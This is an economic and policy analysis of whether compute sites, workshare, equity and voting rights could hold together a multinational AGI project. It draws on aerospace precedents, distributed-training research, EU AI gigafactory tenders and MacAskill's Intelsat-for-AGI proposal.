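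The holder of a hostage may be tempted to invent a breach as an excuse to keep it. Williamson's example is a king who loves two daughters equally and must give one as a hostage. He should choose the less attractive one, because the other side will have less reason to keep her. The industrial equivalent is a plant whose loss would badly hurt the project but that is of little use to the host alone. An Airbus wing factory fits fairly well, while a general electronics factory would be more tempting to keep.

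### Would the workers have had other jobs?

The local benefit of guaranteed work is easy to overstate. ESA says its Earth observation activities funded in 2022 supported 30,000 job-years and more than €2.4 billion of GDP. These figures measure the local benefit only if the workers and machines would otherwise have been idle, but satellite engineers can usually find other work.

For example, suppose half of each euro goes on wages and half the workers would otherwise have been unemployed. If the country gains nothing else from the work, *b* is 0.25. If only one worker in five would have been unemployed, *b* falls to 0.10. The country would then need €200 million of work to close the same gap, at a premium of €30 million, so paying cash is cheaper.

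New skills could raise the benefit again, but good estimates are hard to find. The UK government's *Returns and Benefits from Public Space Investments 2021* (2021) found that the vast majority of studies covered only some of the possible effects, and that their results were often hard to compare.

A government deciding whether to join will use its own estimate of what the work is worth, even if that estimate is exaggerated. If a minister counts every job in a new plant as a gain, the project can win that minister over with a smaller workshare, but the country's citizens get a worse deal. The government may also change its mind if its auditors later find that the plant has brought little benefit, as Italy's auditors did at Cameri.

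### Prices after the guarantee

Firms have less reason to bid low when they know that work has to come to their country. In the basic example, work loses its advantage over money if the premium rises from 0.15 to 0.25. The price rises of some Ariane 6 subcontractors were much larger than that.

Open competition doesn't remove this problem either. Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, explains that many firms may bid for a contract at first, but the winner then invests in specialised equipment and learns how to do the job, so few others can compete when the contract comes up for renewal. A guarantee therefore does the most harm at the start, when competition would have been strongest. A project can limit the harm by agreeing a price, and a rule for changing it, before it promises the work to a country.

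Williamson thinks Boeing's most serious outsourcing mistake on the 787 was having Vought make the specialised fuselage. Boeing corrected it by taking over the business. A joint project could also buy a failing supplier, but if it had guaranteed the work to the supplier's country, it could not simply move production to another one.

### What the host can threaten

A plant that makes a promise credible can also let the host government threaten to shut it down. Before construction, the other members only had to cover the hesitant government's €20 million shortfall. Once the project depends on the plant, that government can demand nearly €50 million to keep it running if replacing it would cost the other members that much.

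The host's power depends on whether it would carry out its threat to close the plant. It would lose jobs, and perhaps the product it joined the project to get. The other members may be able to find another supplier, as the Americans did after expelling Turkey from the F-35 programme, or keep a second one from the start, as the F-16 programme did for rear fuselages. But a second production line costs money even when nobody needs it. If a spare line added €10 million to the cost of using work in the basic example, the total would be €22 million, and the other members would do better to pay the €20 million in cash.

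## Can AI development be divided among countries without slowing it?

A joint AGI project can promise a member country only work that the project is able to move there. Some work, such as construction, could go to almost any country. Other work is already located in a handful of countries, and the members couldn't move it quickly even if they all agreed to.

The most advanced AI chips are the clearest example. American companies such as Nvidia design most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A project could promise Spain a factory to make them, but the project would wait years for the factory and probably get worse chips than it could buy. Even the EU's programme for large AI data centres will start with American hardware. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm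 to help bidders obtain it, according to Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026).

| Work | Where it is now | Can a project place it by nationality? |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips and chipmaking equipment** | Mostly the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands | Hardly, for many years |
| **Data-centre construction** | Wherever there is land and a grid connection | Yes, with local builders |
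| **Power** | Countries with spare supply | Yes, but prices differ |
| **Training large models** | A few very large sites, many of them American | Among a few well-connected sites |
| **Running finished models** | Many sites | Yes |
| **Research** | Mostly companies in the United States and China | Partly, since a close team is hard to split |
| **Safety testing** | AI companies and some government institutes | Yes, if the testers get enough access |

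Safety testing is probably the easiest skilled work to share. Testers need access to the model but don't have to work near the chips. Having two national teams test the same model is also less wasteful than running two assembly lines for the same aircraft, because each team may find faults that the other missed.

### Why training is hard to split

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. At every step, each group of chips uses its own copy of the model to process part of a batch of text, and calculates how the weights should change to predict that part better. The groups then average these proposed changes, called gradients, and update every copy in the same way. In ordinary *synchronous* training, no group can start the next batch until the averaging is complete.

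If the groups are at different sites, each exchange takes as long as the signal needs to travel plus the time needed to push the data through the cable:

time per exchange = distance × 5 microseconds per kilometre + data ÷ bandwidth

In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI applied this to an extreme case. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical network of 23 data centres in the eastern United States, located next to gas power plants with spare capacity and connected by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. The network would use 10 gigawatts (GW) and train a model with 72 trillion parameters, or weights.

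- The training text has 2,000 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), in batches of 1.1 billion, so the run needs about 1.8 million steps.
- To finish in 100 days, the chips have about 4.8 seconds for each step.
- A signal takes 24 milliseconds to cross the network.
- Sending the gradients takes about another 0.2 seconds, at 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second.

The exchange adds at most 5 per cent to each step, so the run takes up to 105 days instead of 100. The delay could be shorter, because the chips can do some computing while the data is travelling. If the project lays its own cables within one continent, the network would cost about $410 million, compared with roughly $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the racks of chips.

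Splitting a training run across an ocean is harder. Epoch AI notes that the transatlantic cable MAREA carries about a thirtieth of the bandwidth that this design needs. If half of the sites were in Europe and the project had the whole cable to itself, each exchange of updates would take about six seconds, which is longer than the computing. The run would take more than twice as long unless the exchanges and the computing overlapped. A project with members on both sides of the Atlantic would do better to train on one side, or to exchange updates less often.

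Nobody has built Epoch AI's 23-site network, but companies already split the training of individual models across buildings. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several buildings close together. In May 2025 Nvidia tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said Microsoft had signed deals worth over $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

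These companies can choose their sites freely and still seem to prefer large ones. Epoch AI expects them to build single sites of up to about 1 GW, and to spread a training run over several regions mainly when the run needs more than 10 GW. A single campus needs fewer permits and has fewer connections that can fail. It can also run future training methods that require more communication, which a divided system would struggle with.

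### Exchanging updates less often

Researchers at Google DeepMind published a different approach, DiLoCo, in 2023. Each group of chips trains a full copy of the model on its own data for many steps, perhaps 100 or 500, without contacting the others. The groups then average the changes each has made since the last shared version and use the result to produce a new shared version. Exchanging every 500 steps takes about a five-hundredth of the bandwidth of exchanging every step.

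However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the model learns less from the same amount of computing. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates from published experiments that going from one group to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. By extrapolation, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much computing as a single site. The eight-group figure is more relevant to countries, and it is a large loss compared with the 5 per cent that Epoch AI gives for synchronous training over dedicated fibre.

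The loss varies considerably between experiments. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) measured it on a small language model using perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. With two groups, ordinary training scored 34.13, while DiLoCo scored 35.35 with exchanges every 128 steps and 36.37 with exchanges every 512. But with four groups, DiLoCo at 128 steps scored 33.33 and beat ordinary training, so a difference of one point may be mostly noise. The data sent between two groups fell from about 200,000 gigabytes to 94, which is far more than a 128-fold reduction, so the two totals may not count the same traffic.

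A newer version from Google also handles the constant chip failures in very large runs. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes groups that never wait for one another. Each sends pieces of its model to a central synchroniser, which needs only a minimum number of groups to update a piece. When a stalled group returns, it receives the updates it missed.

The team simulated a system with 2.4 million chips, each failing once a year on average, or one failure every 13 seconds across the system. When all the chips worked as a single group, only 40 per cent of their capacity went to useful steps, even though the system could drop failed hardware and carry on. Dividing the chips into 16 groups raised this to 86 per cent. With 150,000 chips, the gain from dividing them was smaller, from 88 to 99 per cent.

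This suggests that dividing a training run into groups can make it faster, but the groups could all be on a single campus. The team used only around a thousand physical chips and simulated the rest. It reports that the models performed about as well as those from ordinary training. That is encouraging, but the result has yet to be shown at the scale of a frontier model.

| System | Parameters | Where the chips were | Result | Type of evidence |
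|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Epoch AI's 10 GW design** | 72 trillion | 23 sites over 4,800 km | Up to 5% more time | Calculation |
| **Gemini 2.5** | Undisclosed | Several nearby buildings | Google released the model | Frontier practice |
| **Nvidia, 2025** | 340 billion | Two sites 1,000 km apart | Used a method similar to Google's | Company test |
| **INTELLECT-1** | 10 billion | Many groups on the internet | About 16% of the time spent on exchanges | Small complete run |
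| **Covenant72B** | 72 billion | Many groups on the internet | Still training in late 2025 | Small run |

The last two projects combine computers that belong to many owners. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in cycles, with the computers working for about 38 minutes and then exchanging data for 7. Epoch AI found that the largest runs of this kind had used about a thousandth of the computing behind a leading model such as xAI's Grok 4. The computing used in such runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs, but Epoch AI doubted that they would catch up this decade.

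A joint project would have an easier task than volunteer networks do. It would do what *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls "distributed" training, in which one central body coordinates distant sites. It would have a few large sites with reliable chips and could pay for fibre, so the slow growth of volunteer networks is weak evidence about its prospects.

### Work that divides more easily

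Sites that only run finished models hardly need to communicate, because each copy can answer questions on its own. A project could therefore give many member countries such a site and lose little speed, though it would have to protect every extra copy of the weights.

Many experiments are easy to divide among countries for the same reason. A research team may train hundreds of small models to compare methods, and each model can be trained at a single site. The researchers can start the runs from another country and collect the results when the runs finish.

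Training itself now includes more work that divides easily. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and its weights then change to favour the attempts that scored best. Epoch AI explains that the sites making the attempts can use a version of the model that is two to five steps old, so they don't have to wait for each update. Prime Intellect used this method for INTELLECT-2, which further trained a model with 32 billion parameters on more than 800 nodes scattered across the internet. Making the attempts took four times as much computing as updating the model, so about 80 per cent of the computing could be divided easily.

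INTELLECT-2 was also small by frontier standards, and its 80 per cent figure may not apply to other runs. But if leading developers continue to shift computing from predicting text to reinforcement learning, the share of training that has to be done in one place should shrink.

### One site or eight

The largest AI data centre in operation is xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts (MW), according to a ranking that Epoch AI published in September 2026. Epoch AI's two studies imply a cost of about $24 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, including the chips, so a site of that size would cost $23 billion to $28 billion. At $1.15 to the euro, that is about two and a half to three times ESA's 2026 budget of €8.26 billion. The site is a one-off purchase, but its chips may need replacing after about five years. If ESA's budget stayed at its 2026 level, one site would cost roughly half of the agency's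 five-year spending of about €41 billion.

Suppose a joint project wants 1 GW of capacity for five years. It can build one site in the member with the cheapest power, or one site of 125 MW in each of eight members. The costs of buildings, chips and fibre below follow Epoch AI's figures, with 4,000 kilometres of fibre between the eight sites. The rest are illustrative assumptions:

- Power costs $50 per megawatt-hour at the single site and an average of $80 at the eight.
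- The single site needs 300 security staff and each smaller one needs 150, at $150,000 a year per person.
- A smaller site gets its grid connection in 36 months.

| Five-year costs | One site of 1 GW | Eight sites of 125 MW |
|---|---|---|
| **Buildings** | $9.0bn | $9.0bn |
| **Chips and racks** | $15.0bn | $15.0bn |
| **Network between sites** | none | $0.3bn |
| **Electricity** | $2.2bn | $3.5bn |
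| **Security staff** | $0.2bn | $0.9bn |
| **Total** | $26.4bn | $28.7bn |
| **Wait for a grid connection** | over 55 months | 36 months |
| **Length of a 100-day training run** | 100 days | up to 105 days |

The eight sites cost about 9 per cent more. That is much less than the premium of at least a third that European governments paid to build F-16s at home, mainly because both versions use the same chips, which make up more than half of the cost. The true figure would be higher if small data centres cost more per megawatt to build.

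More than half of the extra cost is for electricity, which is more expensive because sites are chosen by nationality. If the project could put all eight sites where power costs $50, the extra cost would fall to less than 4 per cent. A project that wants to spread its sites could therefore save money by choosing among members with cheap power instead of promising every member a site.

Saving money on the network would be a mistake. If the sites used DiLoCo over ordinary connections and lost as much efficiency as in the experiments with eight groups, they would need 50 per cent more computing for the same result. That would waste a third of the capacity, about $8 billion of buildings and chips, to save $0.3 billion on fibre and switches.

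Building eight sites instead of one could take less time or more. Epoch AI reports that requests to connect more than 200 MW to the American grid take over 55 months. Smaller sites might therefore open well before a large one. However, companies have shortened the wait by generating their own power on site at first, as xAI did at the original Colossus. And if each of the eight sites has a one in five chance of a serious delay, there is only a 17 per cent chance that all of them open on time. The project could start without a late site, but a 100-day run would then take about 114 days on the other seven, plus the time for exchanges.

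### How Europe is spreading its AI sites

The EU is already dividing AI computing among its members through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys supercomputers together with participating countries. It started with "AI Factories", which offer computing time and support to researchers, start-ups and small firms. The first seven were for Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg, Spain and Sweden, and the next six shared about €485 million of European and national money, according to ActuIA. There are now 19 AI Factories and 13 smaller "antennas", according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

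The most powerful AI Factory, JUPITER in Germany, has the equivalent of about 24,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip that analysts use as a unit of computing capacity. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the world's largest data centres at about 300,000. Six AI Factories for €485 million is about €80 million each, which is useful for a start-up but far too little to train a leading model.

The EU is trying to build bigger sites, which it calls "AI gigafactories". In 2025 it asked who might want to build one and received 76 proposals for 60 sites in 16 member states, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Consultations*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had expected four or five. The Commission then raised the number of sites it would fund to seven, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. With so much interest, it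 could have chosen fewer, larger sites instead. EuroHPC JU expects the seven to be in at least seven member states.

EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) sets out two sizes:

| | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of projects** | 4 | 3 |
| **First phase, minimum** | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 |
| **Second phase, minimum** | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| **EU money, first phase** | €100m each | €200m each |
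| **EU money, both phases** | up to €500m each | up to €1bn each |

National governments must at least match the EU's money, and private investors pay for most of each site, which EuroHPC JU expects to cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion. At the minimum sizes, the seven gigafactories together would have 220,000 H100-equivalents in the first phase, and one of the largest data centres had more than that in 2025. They would reach 600,000 in the second phase, but EU money for that depends on the budget that starts in 2028. Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that only about €1 billion has been committed, which matches the EU's share of the first phase.

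The seven sites will also operate separately, each with its own owners, contracts and commercial customers. Governments will buy a share of each site's computing time. If a government wants to train a very large model, the site only has to make its best effort to provide enough chips at once.

#### Paying only for a site at home

The funding rules for the gigafactories resemble ESA's fair contribution, in which governments pay according to what their firms have won. Before the call opened, EuroHPC JU explained that each government would commit to funding a gigafactory on its own territory and would owe nothing if none were chosen there. A government could therefore promise the money without risking that it would be spent abroad. But governments can't take part in the evaluation, so they can't be sure of getting a site.

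Under EuroHPC JU's rules, a project with sites in several countries can earn a high score for impact by strengthening more national or regional ecosystems. But at least one site has to reach 75,000 H100-equivalents, and EuroHPC JU doesn't count smaller sites when it scores a project's scale. In its example, a project with sites of 100,000, 150,000 and 20,000 gets credit for 250,000. These rules limit how thinly a consortium can spread its chips, whereas ESA's return coefficient sets no such limit for contracts.

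#### Delays before construction

The selection of AI gigafactory consortia was at one point due by the end of 2025, but EuroHPC JU opened the call only in July 2026, with a deadline of 12 November. Infobae reported on 22 October that nobody had submitted a bid. The deadline then moved to 3 December. In early November, EuroHPC JU postponed it to 4 February 2027 for the medium-sized sites so that member states could finish their budget procedures, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The deadline for the large sites later moved to 30 December to give bidders more time, as El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports.

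Virkkunen called the delay "very regrettable" and said that member states had asked for more time to arrange finance and contracts, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). Jan Kavalírek, who works on a Czech bid, told Lupa.cz in *Sliby vs. realita* that another unexpected postponement did not look very professional. The German AI association, KI Bundesverband (2026), had warned about timing months earlier. Some governments planned to use money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund, which they had to commit by June 2026 and spend by August, and the association considered those deadlines impossible to meet for projects this complex.

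Only part of the delay comes from dividing the sites among countries. Any investor would need time to arrange several billion euros, and the last extension for the large sites was meant to help the bidders. But the two extra months for the medium-sized sites came from waiting for national budgets. Exchanging gradients between sites would add only a few days to a 100-day training run, so in Europe, at least, getting governments to coordinate has so far caused more delay than splitting training across sites would.

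### One talent hub and a few compute hubs

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, wants Europe to concentrate its AI efforts much more. Its "CERN for AI" would put researchers in one talent hub and chips in one to five compute hubs. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) argue in *Building CERN for AI* that the AI Factories lack a targeted research strategy and the scale and concentration for frontier work. They estimate that their institute would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. The gigafactories are supposed to attract about €30 billion in public and private money, so the two plans differ more in how they would organise the spending than in the amount.

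Separating the researchers from the chips makes sense because people can control a data centre remotely. Splitting up the researchers would be riskier. Petropoulos and colleagues want in-house teams to work closely together so that they can exchange ideas quickly and keep them secure. The wiring faults that built up between Airbus's national teams on the A380 support their view. The institute's programme directors would also fund work at universities and companies, which would give members without a hub some chance of research contracts.

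The compute hubs could be in different countries without slowing training much if the institute connected them with dedicated fibre. The institute's budget is a tighter limit than the distance between hubs. At the costs Epoch AI gives, €30 billion would buy a little over 1 GW of computing capacity, with little or nothing left for researchers. Five equal hubs would each have at most about a quarter of the capacity of Colossus 2, and they would compete with it only if they could train as one system.

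Petropoulos and colleagues suggest starting with the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, plus trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. That could mean more than 30 members, at most six of which would have a hub of either kind. The others could still run finished models, test them for safety or carry out experiments, all of which need far fewer chips in one place.

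## Would domestic compute sites hold a joint AGI project together?

By early December 2026 no group of governments was building AGI together, so the evidence comes from proposals and from comparisons with aircraft and satellites. Governments signed several AI agreements that autumn, but for other purposes. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) describes a plan to use AI in science and give researchers more computing. The United States and nine partners agreed to protect AI supply chains (Anews, *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*, 2026). Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed the "Paris call", a later declaration on AI safety (BetaKit, *Government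 of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*).

The closest thing to a joint project is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the Commission on 2 December. The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes a non-profit laboratory with more than €1 billion in initial funding, including €800 million from private partners over five years. The laboratory is due to open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. It will work on subjects such as simulation and models of the physical world, so it is much narrower than an AGI project.

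The seven governments also plan to give the laboratory 100 million hours of chip time a year, equal to about 11,400 chips running continuously. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, they would reserve time on public machines instead of building new sites, and they have not announced how they will divide the hours. So they were willing to start a joint laboratory without being promised sites at home, although none of them has yet had to pay for a very large site abroad.

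### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher Will MacAskill has made the most concrete proposal for a joint AGI project. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI" and sets it out, with a draft treaty, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips. The main terms are:

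- The United States gets 52 per cent of the equity and the votes, and the eight other founders share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent is for all countries that follow the project's rules, whether or not they join. Later members, including companies, can buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies do not vote.
- Half of the computing capacity is in the United States and half is in the other founding countries.
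- The leaders of all the founding countries have access to switches that shut the data centres down.
- The project encrypts the model weights and gives each founder a part. Two-thirds of the founders have to agree before anyone can decrypt them.
- One or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, develop the AI under contract.
- Members stop training the most advanced models outside the project.

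None of MacAskill's reasons for where to put the data centres concerns jobs. He wants half of them in the United States because that would make the American government more likely to join, and because electricity there is generally cheaper and its supply easier to expand. The switches and encryption are meant to stop the United States from taking full control once AGI exists. Putting the other half of the data centres abroad presumably has the same purpose, though he gives no separate reason for it.

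This allocation of sites is very different from juste retour. The eight other founders would hold 15 per cent of the equity, invest in proportion to it, and host 50 per cent of the computing. If ESA's return coefficient applied to sites, theirs would be about 3. The draft treaty gives later members no sites, although together they could buy more equity than those eight founders hold.

MacAskill is unsure about all this. Forethought, the research organisation that published the proposal, describes the series it belongs to as work in progress (*The International AGI Project Series*, 2026). He explains in a footnote that he has grown more hesitant since he first wrote the proposal, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems do what people intend (Forethought).

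### What a host gains

Suppose the project has 10 GW of capacity, with 5 GW in the United States and 625 MW in each of the eight other founding countries. By Epoch AI's figures, each 625 MW site would cost $15 billion to $19 billion, mostly for chips, but each host would have invested only about $5 billion or $6 billion on average. These sizes are illustrative, but MacAskill wants training runs several times larger than companies would otherwise attempt.

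Building such a site takes many workers for a short time. The first Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, needed 6,400 people to build 1 GW, according to Built In's *How to Land a Six-Figure Data Center Job*. At the same ratio, a 625 MW site would need about 4,000 people.

Permanent jobs are much scarcer, and the estimates differ a good deal.

| | Permanent jobs per 100 MW | Implied for a 625 MW site |
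|---|---|---|
| **Most automated campuses (Latitude Media)** | 25–40 | 160–250 |
| **Google's Kansas City campus, forecast (Built In)** | 40 | 250 |
| **All US data centres, 2024 (Food & Water Watch)** | about 150 | about 940 |
| **Virginia's data centres (George Mason University)** | about 300 | about 1,900 |

The energy news outlet Latitude Media gives the lowest figure, which is probably the best guide to a new site. The advocacy group Food & Water Watch estimated that 23,000 people in the United States had permanent data-centre jobs in 2024, when the country had about 15,300 MW of capacity. George Mason University (2026) cites about 15,000 permanent jobs in Virginia alone, half of them for contractors. The table divides that number by Virginia's 5,050 MW, but Virginia has many older and smaller data centres, which need more people per megawatt. In *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*,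 Oracle executive Pitcock (2026) says a site usually has more than a thousand jobs, but he doesn't relate that number to the site's size, and his company builds data centres.

At the lowest staffing levels, a host would get one permanent operator for every $60 million to $120 million spent on its site, and the site might have more guards than operators. By comparison, Italy's F-35 programme had about one worker for every €340,000 spent on the Cameri complex.

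Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* also finds a small effect on jobs. Companies tend to build data centres in places that are already growing, which makes the effect look larger than it is. Brookings therefore compared American counties that got a large data centre with counties where a company announced one and then cancelled it. In a typical county, the data centre added roughly 100 to 200 jobs. Wages did not change, and house prices rose by 2 to 5 per cent. The estimate is rough because there were only 52 cancelled projects to compare with. *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities* (Yue and Zeng, 2026) found hardly any effect in rural areas, where a project looking for land and power might well build.

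Taxes could be worth more to the host than the jobs. Since July 2026 Virginia has charged data centres 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a 625 MW site running at full load would pay about $60 million a year. The project's members would share this cost, so the tax would work much like a cash payment to the host that few voters would notice. But the host might have to give up revenue to get the site. Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centres cost the state about $1.6 billion in the 2025 fiscal year.

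Hosting data centres can raise electricity costs and provoke local opposition. In the grid region that serves 13 states in the eastern United States, the cost of power supply rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year, and Brookings attributes nearly two-thirds of the increase to data centres. More than 100 American communities have passed moratoriums on building them. Latitude Media argues that most of the lasting jobs are in the power plants that supply a data centre, so a host should ask for new plants too. That would also protect its other electricity customers. Without new supply, higher electricity bills may outweigh the political credit a minister gets for opening a site.

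### Who can run the chips

Host governments may care more about access to computing than about jobs. *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, complained in December that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year. A government worried about such restrictions may want chips on its own soil.

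But hosting a site doesn't guarantee that a country can use it. The project could promise Canada a tenth of the computing time on a site in Texas, and Canadian researchers could use it from Ottawa. If the chips were in Alberta but an American company controlled their software and the keys to the models, Canada's access would still depend on the company. Canada would still get the construction wages and taxes, and it would keep the jobs as long as the site kept running. In a dispute, it could cut the power or lock the doors, but it might not be able to run anything on the chips. F-35 partners depend on American software in much the same way.

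The economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) makes a related objection in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*. She criticises proposals for Europe to attract American data centres with permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks in exchange for access to American models, calling this a recipe for further capture. She is right about sites that American companies own and operate. Her criticism has less force if the host owns the chips, can run other models on them and has a vote in the project, because these terms matter more than where the site is.

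### If the leading country expels a host

A site abroad is a hostage in Williamson's sense, because the leading country would lose the equipment if it broke its promises. How much it would lose depends on how many hosts act together. The table assumes that the project has no spare chips and that training slows in proportion to lost capacity.

| Hosts that cut off their sites | Capacity lost | Length of a 100-day training run |
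|---|---|---|
| **One** | 6.25% | 107 days |
| **Four** | 25% | 133 days |
| **All eight** | 50% | 200 days |

If the United States expelled only one host, it would lose a week and a site worth $15 billion to $19 billion. An American government that thought it was close to AGI might readily accept that. If all eight hosts responded, the run would take twice as long. MacAskill suggests that the other founders form a coalition before they negotiate with the United States, to strengthen their bargaining power. The same coalition would be needed later to make the sites an effective deterrent.

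Turkey was removed from the F-35 programme even though its share of the work made removal expensive. A compute site would be easier to replace than Turkey's factories in one respect, because the project could move a training run to other suitable chips without needing new tools or trained machinists. If chips were scarce, though, the project might have none to spare.

The expelled host would probably be better off than Turkey was with its fuselage factories, because it would have a large building and a grid connection that many customers could use, and perhaps the chips. But if it had no usable copy of the model, it would have lost the main thing it joined to get, as Turkey lost its F-35s.

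The deterrent also weakens once the model is finished. Before then, losing half of the computing capacity would delay AGI. Afterwards, the United States would still have the finished model and 5 GW to run it on. Losing the other half would be a large commercial loss, but the United States might think sole control of AGI was worth far more. The sites are therefore weakest as a deterrent against the United States taking sole control of the finished model, which is the betrayal MacAskill most wants to prevent.

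MacAskill's other safeguards are meant to help with this. The founders could shut down the American data centres too, if the switches worked. But the United States could look for the switches on its own territory and disable them first, and he also doubts it would accept them. In a milder version, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden, each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy its own if others break the agreement. This version is more credible because a government that controls the building can destroy the chips inside without anyone else's cooperation.

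### If a host seizes its site

The host could also break the agreement. If it seized its site, it would get equipment worth about three times what it had invested. But it would need more than four years with the site's 625 MW to repeat a training run that took the full project 100 days, so it would need the model weights to catch up.

The encryption would protect stored weights fairly well. MacAskill suggests a method such as Shamir's Secret Sharing, which splits a key into pieces so that a set number of them can recover it, while fewer reveal nothing about it. If nine founders each held one piece and six pieces were needed, neither the United States nor a single host could decrypt the weights alone. However, six of the other founders could decrypt them without the United States, and the US government might object to that.

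Chips can only compute with decrypted weights, so every site that trains or runs the model has to hold a usable copy. Hardware that keeps the weights encrypted outside the processor would make them harder to extract, but nobody can be sure how long it would withstand a government with the machines in its possession. Besides the government that signed the treaty, a later government, a disloyal employee or an invading army could gain control of a site.

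Most of the proposed founders would lose a lot by seizing their domestic compute site. They would forfeit their equity and votes, and the other members could stop selling them chips. Any model they took would soon be out of date if the project continued without them. This makes seizure by the Netherlands or Canada unlikely, although it would become more attractive if the stolen model could improve itself without new chips.

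The project could make seizure pointless by keeping the keys away from the host and giving it chips that work only as part of the larger system. This is consistent with Williamson's advice to offer a hostage that the other side has little use for. But such a site would also be useless to a host that the others had expelled, and the host wants one that it can keep using after a quarrel. One compromise is to let the host own general-purpose chips and run its own models on them, while the project keeps its newest weights elsewhere.

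### If a host is outvoted

A host is far more likely to be outvoted than expelled. For example, the project might build a site in another country first, or spend less on the safety research the host cares about. With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States could settle most questions alone. Forethought intends this, since its core idea is to give other countries real influence over only a few decisions.

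The site would give its host little leverage in such a dispute. Nobody would believe a threat to destroy billions of dollars' worth of chips over next year's budget. A threat to cut the power for a few days is more believable, but doing so would delay a training run only slightly and give the other members a reason to build the next site elsewhere.

Voting rules offer better protection. For major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, MacAskill wants two-thirds of the votes plus the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four of the nine founders could block such a decision. The second condition is essential, but he left it out of the draft treaty, which includes only the first. Equity owned by companies would carry no votes, so if they bought the full 23 per cent on sale, the American 52 per cent share would become at least 67.5 per cent of the votes. Under the draft treaty,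 the United States could then make even major decisions alone.

Intelsat had a similar problem. The American share of the votes could never fall below 50.5 per cent, according to MacAskill and Hadshar. Important decisions needed 12.5 per cent on top of the American votes, so at least some Europeans had to agree. On budgets, contracts and launches, this extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement, which was the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. The Europeans could delay such a decision but couldn't stop it on their own. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

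Intelsat's members also got better terms later. The first agreements were temporary, and the permanent ones of 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent. MacAskill wants temporary terms too, with permanent ones to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But in 1973 Intelsat still needed ground stations that other countries owned, whereas the United States may need its partners much less once it has AGI. A host that is unhappy with its votes should therefore try to change them before the model is finished.

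### Sites compared with other side payments

| | Value to the member | Cost to the project | Delay | Security risk | Would the leader keep its promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute site** | Few jobs, some taxes, perhaps usable chips | Moderate if power is cheap | Possibly years for a new site | High if it holds weights | More likely, especially if hosts act together |
| **Equity** | Potentially very large | A share of future profits | None | Low | Uncertain once the profits are large |
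| **Voting rights** | High for a member that fears bad decisions | Slower decisions | Small, unless members block each other | Low | Likely if others can enforce the result |
| **Guaranteed model access** | High, and useful to most of the economy | Computing time | None | Low if the model stays elsewhere | Uncertain, since access is easy to cut off |
| **Cash** | Its face value | Its face value, plus political trouble | None | None | Certain if paid in advance |

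Guaranteed access to the finished model is probably the most useful side payment for most members. It is cheap to provide, and it benefits hospitals and companies across the country instead of one district. Its main weakness is that the model's owner can withdraw it within hours. A member that accepts access as its reward should therefore ask for something that deters withdrawal, such as a domestic compute site. A deposit that the member would receive if the project cut off its access could also deter withdrawal, without adding a building to guard.

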